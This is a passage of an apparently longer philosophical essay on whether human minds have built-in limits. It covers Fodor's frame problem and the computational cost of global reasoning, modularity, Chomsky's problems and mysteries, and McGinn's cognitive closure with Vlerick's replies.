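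Fodor asks how a mind picks out the beliefs it should reconsider. Suppose a doctor who relies on an aspirin trial learns that a pharmacist at one hospital swapped the bottles. She will doubt the results from that hospital, and perhaps any other trial the pharmacist supplied. She won't reconsider her belief about the capital of Peru, and she doesn't seem to check first whether that belief is relevant.

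In the 1970s, researchers in artificial intelligence tried to solve such problems by storing knowledge in packets, which they called *frames* or *scripts*. A restaurant script, for example, might describe customers sitting down, ordering, eating and paying. A program with this script can infer that a customer who ordered soup probably ate it, without searching everything it has stored about soup.

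Fodor thinks scripts only restate the problem. The program still has to select the script that applies and detect when something outside it matters. If the customer reads in a newspaper that the restaurant's supplier has sold contaminated vegetables, he may not eat the soup. A program could handle this if its restaurant script were linked to its information about food suppliers, but then someone has to decide which links to include. With only a few links, the program will miss relevant facts, and with links to everything, it will have to search its whole memory again. Fodor concluded that the more global a mental process is, "the less anybody understands it".

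### The cost of consulting everything

Computer scientists have since shown why weighing everything together is so difficult. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which each claim is a point, arrows show which claims directly affect the probability of which others, and a table at each point gives the probabilities. A person could in principle enter everything she believes, add a new piece of evidence, and calculate how probable each claim has become.

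The obvious way to do this is to check every combination of true and false. For 100 claims there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, and a machine checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Better methods take advantage of the missing arrows, since most claims do not affect one another directly. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, many of which have no known fast method.

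In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating the probability of a claim, given some evidence, is NP-hard for any fixed margin of error smaller than 0.5. A margin of 0.5 is useless, because anyone can achieve it by always answering "50%".

These results are about the hardest networks, and many others are easy. If there is only one route of influence between any two claims, and each claim depends directly on only a few others, the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of claims. Exact inference also stays manageable in networks with a small *treewidth*, which roughly measures how far the pattern of connections departs from a branching tree. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in 2011 that psychologists cannot make a Bayesian theory of thought realistic just by saying that people approximate, and must also say what restrictions make the problems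 people face easy enough.

Restricting what a checker considers can make it miss something. Suppose someone treats six trials of a drug as independent evidence, which keeps the calculation simple. If one company paid for all six and employed the same statistician, the trials may share a mistake. Including that link makes the calculation harder, but leaving it out makes the reader overconfident, just as twelve books that all copied Bell might persuade someone that Cole never spoke.

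We should not expect any general method to weigh every body of beliefs correctly and always finish quickly, though none of this shows that the brain uses Bayesian networks. A person who has to decide by this evening must leave out some of what they know or risk getting the answer wrong.

### A mind made of modules

Some researchers conclude from this that central systems must be modular after all. *Massive modularity* is the view that the mind consists largely or entirely of modules, including those for reasoning, planning and decision making (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Carruthers gives what he considers the only argument for the view as a whole, which is that any mechanism that had to consult all or even a large share of a person's beliefs would face an unmanageable number of combinations. He concludes that thinking must be done by mechanisms that each consult only a few beliefs.

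These modules are less restricted than Fodor's. Carruthers, drawing on the anthropologist Dan Sperber, allows a module to accept a thought on any subject, as long as it processes that thought using only a limited store of information. He still has to explain how people combine ideas from different modules, come up with new ones, and decide which to believe.

He thinks language combines the outputs of different modules. One module might produce the thought that a toy is in the corner with the long wall on the left, and another that the toy is by the blue wall. The language module can combine these into "The toy is in the corner with the long blue wall on the left". The person then says this sentence silently to themselves, and the other modules process it as if it were heard speech and produce further conclusions.

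New ideas come from a mechanism that makes up sentences to try out. A child notices that a banana is shaped a bit like a telephone, forms the sentence "The banana is a telephone", remembers that people use telephones to call grandma, and pretends to call her. Adults do something similar when they suppose a theory is true and ask what would follow.

Carruthers suggests that people decide whether to believe a sentence they have made up much as they decide whether to believe someone else. Even very young children reject "Fish live in trees" because it conflicts with what they know. To test "Buffaloes are dangerous", a person can search their memory for beliefs about buffaloes and about harmless things, and see whether any conflict with it. Meanwhile their modules draw conclusions from the sentence, which prompt further searches. Carruthers says this gives "a fair approximation" to checking the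 sentence against all one's beliefs.

The approximation will miss some conflicts. Suppose a woman remembers that her uncle lets his toddlers play among the herd, and would realise, if she thought about it, that his herd are buffaloes. Searching her memory for "buffalo" or "harmless" may not turn this up, since she never described the herd to herself in those words. She then has evidence against the claim but doesn't use it. Carruthers can accept this, because he only wants to explain what people do, but it means someone who finds no conflict can't be sure there is none.

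To account for simplicity and scope, Carruthers uses a theory of conversation by Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson. In this theory, listeners start with the meaning of a remark that comes to mind most easily, and stop as soon as they find one that is informative enough for the effort. Carruthers thinks people could adapt this habit to their own ideas, as a rule of believing the simplest and most informative sentence.

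Stopping early works well in conversation because speakers want to be understood and choose their words so that the first meaning to come to mind is usually the right one. Nobody arranges the evidence about a drug to make the first explanation right. If the first explanation of a trial's results is simple and informative, a person who follows the rule will accept it, even if a better one would have come to mind next.

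### Global results from local steps

Pinker does not think that the mind must either use small, sealed-off mechanisms or search everything it knows. Fodor claims in his 2000 book that a classical computer responds only to the parts of a representation and their arrangement, as a person can check the spelling of a word without looking at the words around it. Yet the importance of a thought often depends on its context. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago, but not a plan to drive there.

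Pinker finds this example unconvincing, since even "the stupidest reasoning system" could have an instruction to check the wind before sailing. But that instruction exists only because a programmer thought of the wind, and Fodor's difficulty is with everything nobody thought of, such as a strike by lock operators.

*Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* (2008) also rejects Fodor's argument, and narrows the issue to global properties of a belief that change with the surrounding beliefs and affect how people think, as the effect of "no wind tomorrow" seems to do. Global properties that stay the same whatever the surrounding beliefs pose no problem for the computational theory.

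Pinker's main reply is that many small steps can add up to a global result. A soap film stretched across a wire frame settles into the shape with the smallest area, although each molecule is pulled only by its neighbours.

In a *constraint satisfaction network*, each point stands for a possible state of affairs and has a value for how likely that state is. Points that fit together raise one another's values, and points that conflict lower them. The values keep changing until they settle.

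Pinker's example is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube in which either of two faces can look nearer. Some points in the network stand for "corner A is closer than corner B" and others for the reverse. Each point responds only to those connected to it, but together they settle on one consistent cube. Pinker thinks people could reason about other subjects in the same way. Liquid mercury might remind someone of water, which is liquid only at certain temperatures. They might then realise that a metal can also be solid or liquid depending on its temperature.

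This is a good answer to the claim that local steps can never produce a global result, but it gives less assurance that the result is correct. The Necker cube drawing supports two interpretations equally well, yet the network settles on one. A network can also settle on a set of beliefs that fit together fairly well when a different set would fit better, and it cannot take account of a fact that has no connection to the question.

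Pinker adds that people divide the world into domains, such as physical objects, living things, minds and artefacts, and make different basic assumptions about each. To predict how a rock will bounce, people look at its size and shape without considering what it might think. Such assumptions rule out many useless lines of thought. But if Miyake's team had kept to the assumptions people make about trees, it would also have ruled out the cedars as a source of evidence about the Sun.

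Fodor objects that choosing a shortcut can require as much global judgement as answering the original question. Someone who can't decide whether to invest in potato futures might follow Jones's advice instead, but how much to trust Jones depends on everything they know about Jones. Pinker answers that Fodor is assuming people make such decisions *reliably*. In the dot-com bubble, people relied on whatever cues were at hand, buying shares because everyone else was or because a brother-in-law or a confident stranger on the telephone recommended them, and many of these people were wrong.

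Pinker's answer describes how people think more convincingly than Fodor's picture of a mind that weighs everything it knows. But it explains ordinary judgement by accepting that people often overlook evidence they already have, and an investor who does so may feel no less confident.

### Language models

In 1983 Fodor wrote that artificial intelligence had made almost no progress on global reasoning. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can now answer questions that combine almost any subjects, without anyone writing scripts for them. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that some people attribute this performance to humanlike linguistic and cognitive capacities, and others to shallow pattern matching.

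If the first group is right, Fodor was too pessimistic about what a machine could do. If the second is right, a model may give sensible answers because its training text contains many examples of people picking out what is relevant, and may fail when a question depends on a connection nobody has written down.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tests how models handle the frame problem by posing it as a written prompt. A good answer would be some evidence against Fodor, but the person who writes the prompt has already chosen which facts to mention, and much of the frame problem lies in making that choice. Fodor also said nobody understood how global reasoning works, and engineers could train a model to do it well without being able to explain how the model does it.

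## Chomsky on the questions humans can and cannot answer

Fodor's remark that nobody understands global reasoning leaves open whether anybody ever will. Chomsky thinks humans may never be able to answer some questions, possibly including how scientific creativity works. He came to this view by studying how children learn to talk.

### What a child has to work out

To turn "Eagles can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front and says "Can eagles swim?" A child who hears many such pairs might conclude that the rule is to move the first "can" in the sentence, or that it is to move the "can" that goes with the main verb. The two rules give the same result for short sentences, but not for "Eagles that can fly can swim". Moving the first "can" gives "Can eagles that fly can swim?", which nobody says, while moving the main one gives the correct question, "Can eagles that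 can fly swim?"

Moving the first "can" looks easier, because the child only has to run through the words in order. To find the main "can", she has to treat "eagles that can fly" as a single phrase. Yet children learn to do this. Chomsky (2013) claims in *What Kinds of Creatures Are We?* that every language relies on phrases in this way, for many constructions besides questions. Linguists call this property *structure dependence*.

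In *Chomsky and His Critics*, Antony and Hornstein (2003) explain why the speech children hear seems too little to account for what they learn. A child hears a limited number of sentences but learns a grammar that covers an unlimited number. Some of what she hears is slurred or breaks off halfway. Adults do not systematically correct her mistakes, and she takes little notice when they try. Her attention span and memory are short, so she probably takes in mostly simple sentences, where both rules about "can" give the right answer.

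Chomsky concludes that children must be built to consider only some grammars. The sentences they hear fit many grammars, but all the children in a community end up with much the same one, so something other than the sentences must exclude the rest. Nobody teaches children this restriction, and it can't be specific to English, because a baby from any family will learn Russian if she grows up in Moscow. Chomsky calls this inborn endowment *universal grammar*. It leaves some choices open, such as whether a verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese, and a child can settle those from simple sentences. But it excludes rules that depend on counting words. If he is right, the same endowment that lets a child learn English from so little evidence would also prevent her from learning, in the same way, a language that formed its questions by counting words.

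In 1987 the linguists Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had 30 children aged three to five ask a Jabba the Hutt doll questions, such as whether the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy. Many made mistakes, but none asked, "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" That fits Chomsky's account. But when Ben Ambridge, Caroline Rowland and Julian Pine ran similar tests in 2008, children occasionally made this kind of mistake, and the researchers argued that children might learn the correct rule from the speech around them. Chomsky dismissed such proposals in 2013, saying that every statistical model clear enough to investigate had failed. Large language models now form these questions correctly, so a system with no built-in grammar can learn the rule from text, though these models usually train on far more language than a child hears.

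Chomsky's argument also supports less than he sometimes claims. The lack of evidence shows that a child needs strong preferences among grammars, but not that there are any grammars she cannot consider. A child who tried rules about phrases first, and turned to counting words only after those had failed for years, would learn English just as quickly as a child who could not consider counting at all. Chomsky himself allows that some hypotheses may merely rank too low for people ever to reach them.

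### Languages nobody speaks

The most direct test would be to raise a child in a language that breaks the supposed rules, but ethics committees would not allow it, so researchers have taught such languages to adults instead. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and colleagues published a brain-imaging study of German speakers learning small samples of Italian or Japanese. Some of the rules they learned were real, while others used real words but broke universal grammar. One invented rule always put the word for "not" after the third word of the sentence, so "Paolo eats the pear" became "Paolo eats the not pear" in the negative. Another formed questions by reversing the order of all the words.

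The participants lay in a scanner and judged whether new sentences followed the rules. They learned both the real rules and the invented ones. As they learned the real rules, activity increased in Broca's area, a region at the front left of the brain that is important for language. It did not increase as they learned the invented rules. Chomsky takes this to mean that the participants' brains processed the invented rules as a puzzle rather than as language.

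That may be so, but the study doesn't show that the difference is inborn. The participants had spoken German all their lives, and German grammar also depends on phrases, so years of practice might explain why their brains processed the real rules as language. The study also didn't find a rule that people were unable to learn.

Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied Christopher, a man who needed care in daily life but could read and translate fifteen or more languages. They invented a language called Epun, in which adding an ending to the third word of a sentence emphasised the sentence. Neither Christopher nor a comparison group of people without his disabilities worked out this rule. Chomsky quotes Smith's explanation that presenting the problem in linguistic form seemed to hold people back, since they could easily solve comparable problems outside language.

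People who think they are learning a language look for patterns in the subjects, verbs and phrases, and don't think to count. If they saw rows of coloured beads with a mark on every third bead, they would probably notice the pattern at once. If somebody told them the Epun rule, they could check the ending in any emphatic sentence by counting to three. A person who cannot answer a question with one ability may be able to answer it with another. To show that people cannot answer a question at all, a researcher would have to rule out every ability they have and every combination of those abilities.

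### Problems, mysteries and a rat in a maze

In *Reflections on Language* (1975), Chomsky proposed studying other kinds of learning in the same way as language. For any organism O and domain D, he used LT(O,D) to denote a "learning theory", the system that takes in O's experience of D and produces what O comes to know about it. Humans have one for language, and rats have one for mazes. There is no reason to expect these systems to work alike, or to expect one species to do best at everything.

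If people also have an inborn capacity for constructing scientific theories, it too should make only some theories available. Chomsky calls this conjectured capacity the *science-forming faculty*, and he extended the comparison with language in *Rules and Representations* (1980). Like children learning a language, scientists always have evidence that fits many more theories than anyone considers. Scientists usually take only a handful seriously, and they often agree on which ones.

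The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had noticed this around 1900. He used the word *abduction* for forming a hypothesis to explain a surprising fact. A physicist who sees something odd in the laboratory could blame it on the day of the week, the colour of her dress or the position of Jupiter. Peirce pointed out that there are trillions of such possibilities, but a physicist usually gets close to the right one within a dozen guesses, which would hardly ever happen by chance. He concluded that people have an instinct for guessing, which "puts a limit upon admissible hypotheses".

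Peirce believed that this instinct leads people towards the truth because natural selection had favoured ancestors who guessed well. Chomsky (2009), in *The Mysteries of Nature*, accepts that people have the instinct but rejects this reason for trusting it. He describes the natural sciences as "a kind of chance convergence" between what human minds can do and what is more or less true of the world. Guessing well about predators may have helped people's ancestors survive, but guessing well about atoms can't have. If people owe their success in physics to luck, they have no guarantee of similar success with every other question.

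Chomsky calls questions that fall within human cognitive capacities *problems*, and questions that fall outside them *mysteries*. He often compares people facing a mystery to a rat in a maze that requires prime numbers. Suppose the rat has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and so on) and left at all the others. With enough training it might memorise the turns up to junction 13, but it would not know which way to turn at junction 17. More practice wouldn't help, because a rat cannot form the concept of a prime number. Chomsky cites no experiment, but few people would expect the rat to succeed.

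Chomsky thinks there must be some questions that humans cannot answer, a view similar to Fodor's thesis of epistemic boundedness. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he calls this a truism for anyone who accepts that humans are part of the living world. The genes that give people arms and a mammal's eyes also prevent them from growing wings and an insect's eyes, and he expects their mental capacities to be limited in the same way.

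A mystery is always a mystery for a particular species. Chomsky says that what is a mystery for humans may be instinctive for ants and bees, since people cannot match their feats of navigation without instruments. This comparison is weaker than the one with the rat, because something people cannot do in their heads is not necessarily a mystery to them. A desert ant can wander more than a hundred metres from its nest in search of food and then head straight home across bare ground. No person could do this unaided, but people have found out a good deal about how the ant does it. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf glued stilts to the legs of ants that had just reached some food. The ants walked too far on the way back, as they would if they measured distance by something like counting their steps.

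Anyone who knows about prime numbers can see what the rat is missing, but nobody is in that position with humans, and Chomsky offers no sharp way to tell a mystery from a problem that people will solve later. When he introduced the terms in 1975, he drew the line more loosely. Problems were questions that seemed within reach of fairly well understood methods, and mysteries were questions that remained as obscure as when people first asked them. These definitions describe the state of an inquiry, which can change. In 1927 Bertrand Russell observed that nobody could at present reduce the laws of chemistry to those of physics. Some eminent scientists took this to mean that chemistry was only a way of calculating the results of experiments. But physicists were already replacing the old physics with quantum theory, which soon explained how atoms bond. Chomsky himself tells this story to warn people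 who expect today's neuroscience to explain the mind.

Other questions may stay open because the evidence has been lost. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin argued that people will learn almost nothing about how human cognition evolved, and Chomsky agrees, but neither of them needs to assume the answer would be too hard to understand. Chomsky's candidates for real mysteries are questions such as how people choose what to do. Scientists have learned a lot about how someone reaches for a cup, but in his view they hardly ask why she reaches for it rather than doing something else.

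### Newton's inconceivable force

Chomsky suggests that we could look for human limits by studying what great scientists have found inconceivable. His main example is gravity. From Galileo onwards, leading seventeenth-century scientists hoped to explain nature as a machine whose parts move by touching one another, like clockwork. Galileo thought that people truly understood something only if a craftsman could in principle build a device to duplicate it, and he rejected traditional theories of the tides for that reason.

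Newton's law of gravity failed this test. It gives the strength of the attraction between any two bodies, but it involves nothing that passes between them. Christiaan Huygens called the idea absurd, and Gottfried Leibniz accused Newton of bringing back the occult forces that science had just got rid of. Newton agreed that action at a distance was inconceivable and kept looking for an explanation for the rest of his life. In the meantime, he wrote, it was enough that gravity "does really exist" and acts according to the laws he had given.

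Most later scientists stopped looking for a mechanism. On Chomsky's reading, they gave up trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories of it. In 1927 Russell dismissed the older hope of making the world intelligible as absurd. He remarked that people would call a world of billiard balls "intelligible" only because it would never surprise them enough to show them that they did not understand it.

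A reader can test Newton's law without knowing how gravity crosses empty space. A stone dropped near the ground falls about 4.9 metres in the first second. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as the stone is. According to Newton, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so in one second the Moon should fall 1/3,600 (1/60 × 1/60) as far as the stone, or just under 1.4 millimetres.

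The Moon keeps falling away from the straight line it would follow without gravity, though it doesn't get any closer. It is about 384,400 kilometres away and completes an orbit in 27.3 days, so it travels about 1.02 kilometres a second. For a circular orbit, the fall in one second is the square of the speed divided by twice the distance, which again comes to just under 1.4 millimetres.

Huygens could have followed every line of this calculation. He objected to a force with no mechanism, but that objection doesn't affect the arithmetic. People can therefore have good evidence for a theory about something they cannot picture, as long as they understand the theory well enough to work out its predictions.

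However, confirming the figure of 1.4 millimetres for the Moon gives a reader no reason to think that gravity acts instantly, or that there is nothing between the Earth and the Moon. Einstein's 1915 theory, in which changes in gravity spread at the speed of light through curved space-time, gives almost exactly the same figure, so the reader has no grounds yet for preferring Newton's theory to Einstein's.

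Einstein's theory also makes it harder to treat gravity as a permanent mystery, because it did away with the instant action at a distance that Newton had found absurd. The philosopher David Hume wrote that Newton had returned nature's ultimate secrets to an obscurity in which they "ever will remain", and Chomsky thinks Hume may have been right. Chomsky could answer that curved space-time is no easier to picture, and he does say that later physics introduced "absurdities" of its own. That seems fair, but it suggests a limit on common sense rather than on the theories scientists can form.

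### Is there a faculty for science?

In *What Kind of Creatures Are We?*, a review of the book Chomsky based on his 2013 lectures, Pierre Jacob sees a tension in Chomsky's view. Chomsky applies the distinction between problems and mysteries to science as well as to common sense, but he also recommends that scientists stop expecting the world to be intelligible. If scientists can disregard whatever is mysterious to common sense, then the history of gravity provides no example of a question beyond science, because Newton produced an intelligible theory of it. Chomsky would need a case in which people could not produce even an intelligible theory.

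Jacob also doubts that the science-forming faculty is much like universal grammar. Children learn to talk without lessons, but people have to study to become physicists. Science also depends on cooperation and public disagreement. Nearly every child masters a language within a few years, while most people who have ever lived never learned any physics.

Collins (2002) raises another objection in *On the very idea of a science forming faculty*. He accepts that particular questions can sensibly be called problems or mysteries, but denies that a science-forming faculty best explains the evidence for even a loose general division between them. The history of chemistry supports him. Chemists could not connect their laws to physics because the physics was wrong, not because of any built-in limit on what chemists could think.

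The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in a chapter of Antony and Hornstein's book, proposes that children learn about the world the way scientists do. They form theories, use them to make predictions, and look for better theories when too many of the predictions fail. In an experiment she and Betty Repacholi published in 1997, an adult tasted crackers with disgust and raw broccoli with delight, then held out her hand for more. Children of 14 months gave her crackers, which they liked themselves, but children of 18 months gave her broccoli. The younger children seemed to assume that everybody likes the same things, and the older ones seemed to have replaced that theory with a better one.

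Gopnik agrees with Chomsky that babies are born knowing a good deal. She thinks they start with inborn theories but can later replace every part of them, like sailors who rebuild their ship plank by plank at sea. These inborn theories would then determine where people start but not where they end up. Since humans have come up with relativity and quantum mechanics, she finds it hard to believe that there are questions they are innately unable to understand.

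Chomsky replies in the same volume that Gopnik has not removed the limits. She herself says that people will not formulate or test every logically possible theory, and that their theories change in "relatively orderly, predictable, and constrained ways". He does not think it helps to say that her account allows a much wider range of theories than his, because nobody can measure these ranges. In his 2013 lectures, he points out that even an infinite range can leave things out, as English is infinite but does not include Greek.

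He also finds it implausible that all early learning works like science. Babies a few days old already react differently to different languages, but tamarin monkeys do something similar without any training, so if the babies are testing theories of language, presumably the monkeys are too.

Chomsky is right that Gopnik still needs limits of some kind. But in his reply he also stresses how much science differs from learning to see or talk. Scientists work consciously and over centuries, build on earlier results, and choose which data to collect. These differences are good reasons to doubt that a baby learns the way a scientist does, but they are equally good reasons to doubt that a scientist is like a child learning a grammar, and Chomsky's case for a science-forming faculty relies heavily on that comparison. A child has to make do with the sentences she hears, while scientists who get stuck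 can run a new experiment, build a better telescope, or ask a mathematician for help. Even if only a few theories come naturally to people, we can infer little from that about which ones they could reach after several hundred years of such work.

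## Whether a structured mind must be closed to some truths

Chomsky's case for limits on science depends on how closely doing science resembles learning to talk as a child. Fodor does not need that comparison. In the last pages of his 1983 book, he argues that every mind, human or not, is unable to think some thoughts, because every mind has some structure and any structure leaves something out.

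### Bricks, spiders and David Hume

Fodor's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anything that learns or holds beliefs has some built-in structure. (A brick has almost none, and it doesn't believe anything.)
2. Built-in structure restricts which beliefs a mind can form.
3. Humans learn and hold beliefs.
4. So there are beliefs that humans cannot form.

Premises 1 and 3 are hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which Fodor doesn't prove. In a passage quoted in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014), he says only that it is "hard to see how" a theory could give the mind some structure without implying a restriction of this kind.

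The conclusion also does not establish epistemic boundedness, which Fodor defines to cover only limits of real consequence for knowledge. He would need to add that some of the beliefs humans cannot form are both true and important, and he leaves this open. Some truths that humans cannot reach would not matter. For example, a proof Georg Cantor published in 1891 implies that any system of finite names leaves most numbers unnamed, if we count decimals that go on forever without a pattern. So there are endless truths about particular numbers that nobody can state, because nobody can say which number they mean, but mathematicians manage well without them.

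Fodor thought that humans are epistemically bounded even though he suspected that central systems are not modular. The limits he had in mind therefore do not depend on modules, though people often assume that they do. Modules would produce some limits, since people whose minds consisted entirely of special-purpose mechanisms could not take up a question that suited none of them. But a mind without modules could be limited too. Encapsulation restricts the evidence that a mechanism can consult. A juror who can use everything she knows about bees to judge a witness's story is free of that restriction, but she can still choose only between explanations that she is able to think of.

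Fodor's example is the mind as Hume described it. It has no modules, because one process, the association of ideas, deals with every subject. Yet all its simple ideas are copies of what it has sensed or felt. Hume wrote that nobody can form a proper idea of the taste of a pineapple without tasting one. Such a mind can combine its ideas, imagining a golden mountain after seeing gold and a mountain, but it cannot think of anything whose parts it could never have sensed. Many people who believe in modules would find that limit far too strict.

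In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the British philosopher Colin McGinn argued that such a mind could watch ice melt, and might even sense that something needed explaining, but could not think about the properties of atoms that explain it. It would stay puzzled forever, although there is nothing mysterious about ice. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about human minds, which plainly can think about atoms. But humans must still form their concepts in some way, and he sees no reason to assume that this way leads to an answer to every question they can ask.

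Fodor also compares people with spiders. A spider's nervous system suits it to building webs and catching flies, and nobody finds it odd that there are facts a spider can never consider. Humans can consider far more, but their nervous system also has a particular design. For a mind to have no such limits, its source of hypotheses would have to include the right answer on every subject. Fodor doubts that "any remotely plausible cognitive theory" could guarantee that.

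### A fixed stock of concepts

Fodor had another reason for expecting limits, which was his theory of how people get their concepts, set out in a 1981 essay. Suppose a father calls some of his daughter's blocks "green". She guesses that "green" is his word for blocks of a certain colour, tests the guess on the next block, and finds that it works. She has learned the word but not the concept, because she could not have made the guess unless she could already think of that colour.

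A person can build *complex* concepts, such as *green triangle*, out of concepts she already has. She cannot build a *primitive* concept this way because it has no parts, and Fodor concluded that all primitive concepts are innate. He also thought that very few words can be satisfactorily defined in simpler terms, which makes most concepts primitive. As Vlerick notes, this commits him to an innate concept of a proton. Fodor thought that experience has to trigger an innate concept before a person can use it, so he did not believe that babies have thoughts about protons.

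If he is right, people can think only in combinations of concepts from a fixed stock, and there is "no guarantee" that those combinations include the concepts required for true science.

Geometry shows that a fixed set of operations can produce infinitely many results and still leave some out. The ancient Greeks wanted to construct a cube with exactly twice the volume of a given cube, using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. If the given cube has sides of length 1, the new cube's sides must be the cube root of 2. A compass and straightedge can produce infinitely many lengths from a length of 1, but Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that the cube root of 2 is not one of them, however many steps a person takes.

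Wantzel could prove this because he had a complete list of the permitted steps, but nobody has such a list of primitive human concepts. Vlerick finds it very implausible that Aristotle was born with the building blocks for the concepts of protons and computers. If Aristotle was, then humans are born with so many conceptual building blocks that it is hard to guess what is missing, and Fodor's limit looks less worrying.

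The four-step argument does not depend on this theory. Hume thought that people get their simple ideas from experience, and the minds he described still have limits.

### McGinn and the conscious brain

McGinn calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping the property or understanding the theory. Closure is relative to the type of mind, since armadillos are closed to elementary arithmetic and humans are not. Closure to a property is also no evidence that the property doesn't exist, just as ultraviolet light is real even though humans cannot see it.

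McGinn applies the definition to the question of how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains this. He thinks people could look for P only in their own experience or in the brain. If they examine their experience, they find a pain or a patch of yellow, but nothing that shows how it depends on the brain. If they examine the brain, they perceive it through their senses as an object in space whose parts have sizes, shapes and movements, and McGinn thinks no property of that sort could explain how the object could be conscious.

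Scientists introduce things they cannot perceive in order to explain what they do perceive, and McGinn holds that everything people perceive in a brain has a purely physical explanation. Someone who started from those observations would therefore have no reason to bring in consciousness, or the property that explains it. He expects that our descendants, however intelligent, will be just as stuck if they still form their concepts through perception and introspection.

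Four years later McGinn proposed a general account of human understanding called CALM, for "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings". He conjectured that people understand something by breaking it into simple elements and finding the rules by which these combine. Physicists do this with particles and linguists with words. McGinn thinks that conscious states are not combinations of brain parts in this way, and that the self and free will can't be analyzed this way either.

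Vlerick points out that sciences based on statistics, such as epidemiology, do not seem to fit the conjecture. Researchers in the aspirin trial learned how many deaths aspirin prevents without breaking anything into elements. McGinn could reply that the trial showed that aspirin works, but that understanding how it works means learning what its molecules do to the blood. That reply is reasonable, but it narrows his claim to one kind of understanding, and people often find out what is true without it.

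The argument about the brain has a more serious problem. *Against McGinn's Mysterianism* (Demircioğlu, 2016) argues that McGinn's reasons for thinking we cannot grasp P, the property that explains consciousness, conflict with his belief that P is natural. If no spatial property can explain consciousness, then P is not spatial. But Descartes also thought that nothing spatial could explain the mind, and McGinn calls Descartes's theory supernatural. Demircioğlu accepts that humans may be closed to some properties, because nothing guarantees that our minds can grasp everything in a world that exists independently of us. He objects that this shows only that closure is possible, and that McGinn needs a further reason to think it is actual.

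Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn therefore make claims of very different strength. Fodor's applies to every possible mind but does not identify any question that humans cannot answer. Chomsky's concerns humans as living creatures, and he suggests some likely mysteries without claiming to know where the limit lies. McGinn argues that humans will never explain consciousness. If somebody did explain it, McGinn would be wrong, Chomsky would be wrong about at most one of his suggested mysteries, and Fodor's argument would be unaffected. But nobody could use Fodor's argument to decide whether a particular question is worth pursuing.

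McGinn has since gone further in *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, where he calls closure "a biological law", though he adds that the explanations people have suggested for it "are not very impressive". A law that nobody can explain may still be a law, but people usually accept one because it has a long record of tests, and they cannot test whether a question will stay unanswered for ever.

If McGinn is right about P, people could not even check the correct theory of consciousness. He imagines God offering us P "on a plate". He thinks the mystery would vanish if we could grasp P, but we can't, so the offer would be useless. By contrast, any reader could check Lander and Parkin's four numbers.

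### Different ways to represent the same thing

Vlerick accepts Fodor's conclusion that humans can't use some ways of representing the world, but he denies that this closes any part of the world to them. Suppose two creatures can each identify any point on a flat surface. One uses a pair of numbers, for the distance along and the distance up. The other divides the surface into frames, divides the frame containing the point into smaller frames, and repeats this until it locates the point. Each may be unable to think in the other's way, but both can represent the same point equally precisely. Similarly, a bat and a frog can both locate a fly, the bat by echoes and the frog by sight.

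Vlerick suspects that people who infer from limits on thought that some truths are closed to us picture a true belief as a mirror image of its object, so that each fact has only one accurate representation. He prefers a comparison by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who likens true beliefs to clothes that fit. Many different garments can fit the same body, although the body still determines whether they fit.

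This shows that closure does not follow from limits on representation, though some limits may still hide truths from us. A black-and-white photograph can show the same tomatoes as a colour one, but not which of them are ripe. Vlerick agrees that some parts of the world may turn out to be beyond our understanding.

Where his objection works, the creature that thinks in frames has full understanding and knows where the point is as well as the other creature does. But it may still have trouble checking the other's answers. It can't use the answer "3.2 along and 4.7 up" until somebody converts the numbers into frames, and then it has to trust the conversion.

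### Minds with help

Vlerick also objects that Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn judge what people can know by what an unaided mind can do. McGinn compared the limits of thought with the limits of the body, saying that people can walk and swim but should not even attempt to fly. Vlerick replies that people regularly fly in aeroplanes, and that thinking has aids too.

The Greek problem of doubling the cube shows that a small addition to a set of tools can change what they can construct. If a geometer makes two marks on the straightedge and slides it into position between two lines, he can construct the cube root of 2 exactly. Greek mathematicians knew how to do this more than two thousand years before Wantzel proved it impossible with a compass and unmarked straightedge. His proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply once the straightedge is marked.

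McGinn might answer that aids extend the abilities people already have but can't supply the idea they lack. Vlerick thinks aids can supply ideas too. Immanuel Kant argued that people can conceive of space and time only as separate and absolute. If so, relativity should have been unthinkable, but Einstein thought of it with the help of mathematics and the work of earlier physicists. McGinn therefore needs to show that no possible aid would let people understand consciousness, and Vlerick is right that McGinn has not shown this.

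Some aids help a person understand a subject, while others only help them detect something. Somebody who learns the mathematics of relativity can come to understand the theory, work out what it predicts and notice a mistake in someone else's calculation. A Geiger counter clicks faster near some rocks than near others, so its owner can detect radiation without knowing what radiation is. Of the two people, only the one who learned the mathematics could check a new theory of their subject.

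### Theories that nobody can picture

McGinn's definition of closure mentions both grasping a property and understanding a theory, as if they were much the same. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) argue that this confuses two limits. People are *representationally closed* to some part of the world if they can never develop an accurate theory of it. They are *imaginatively closed* to it if they can develop the theory but can never intuitively grasp what it describes.

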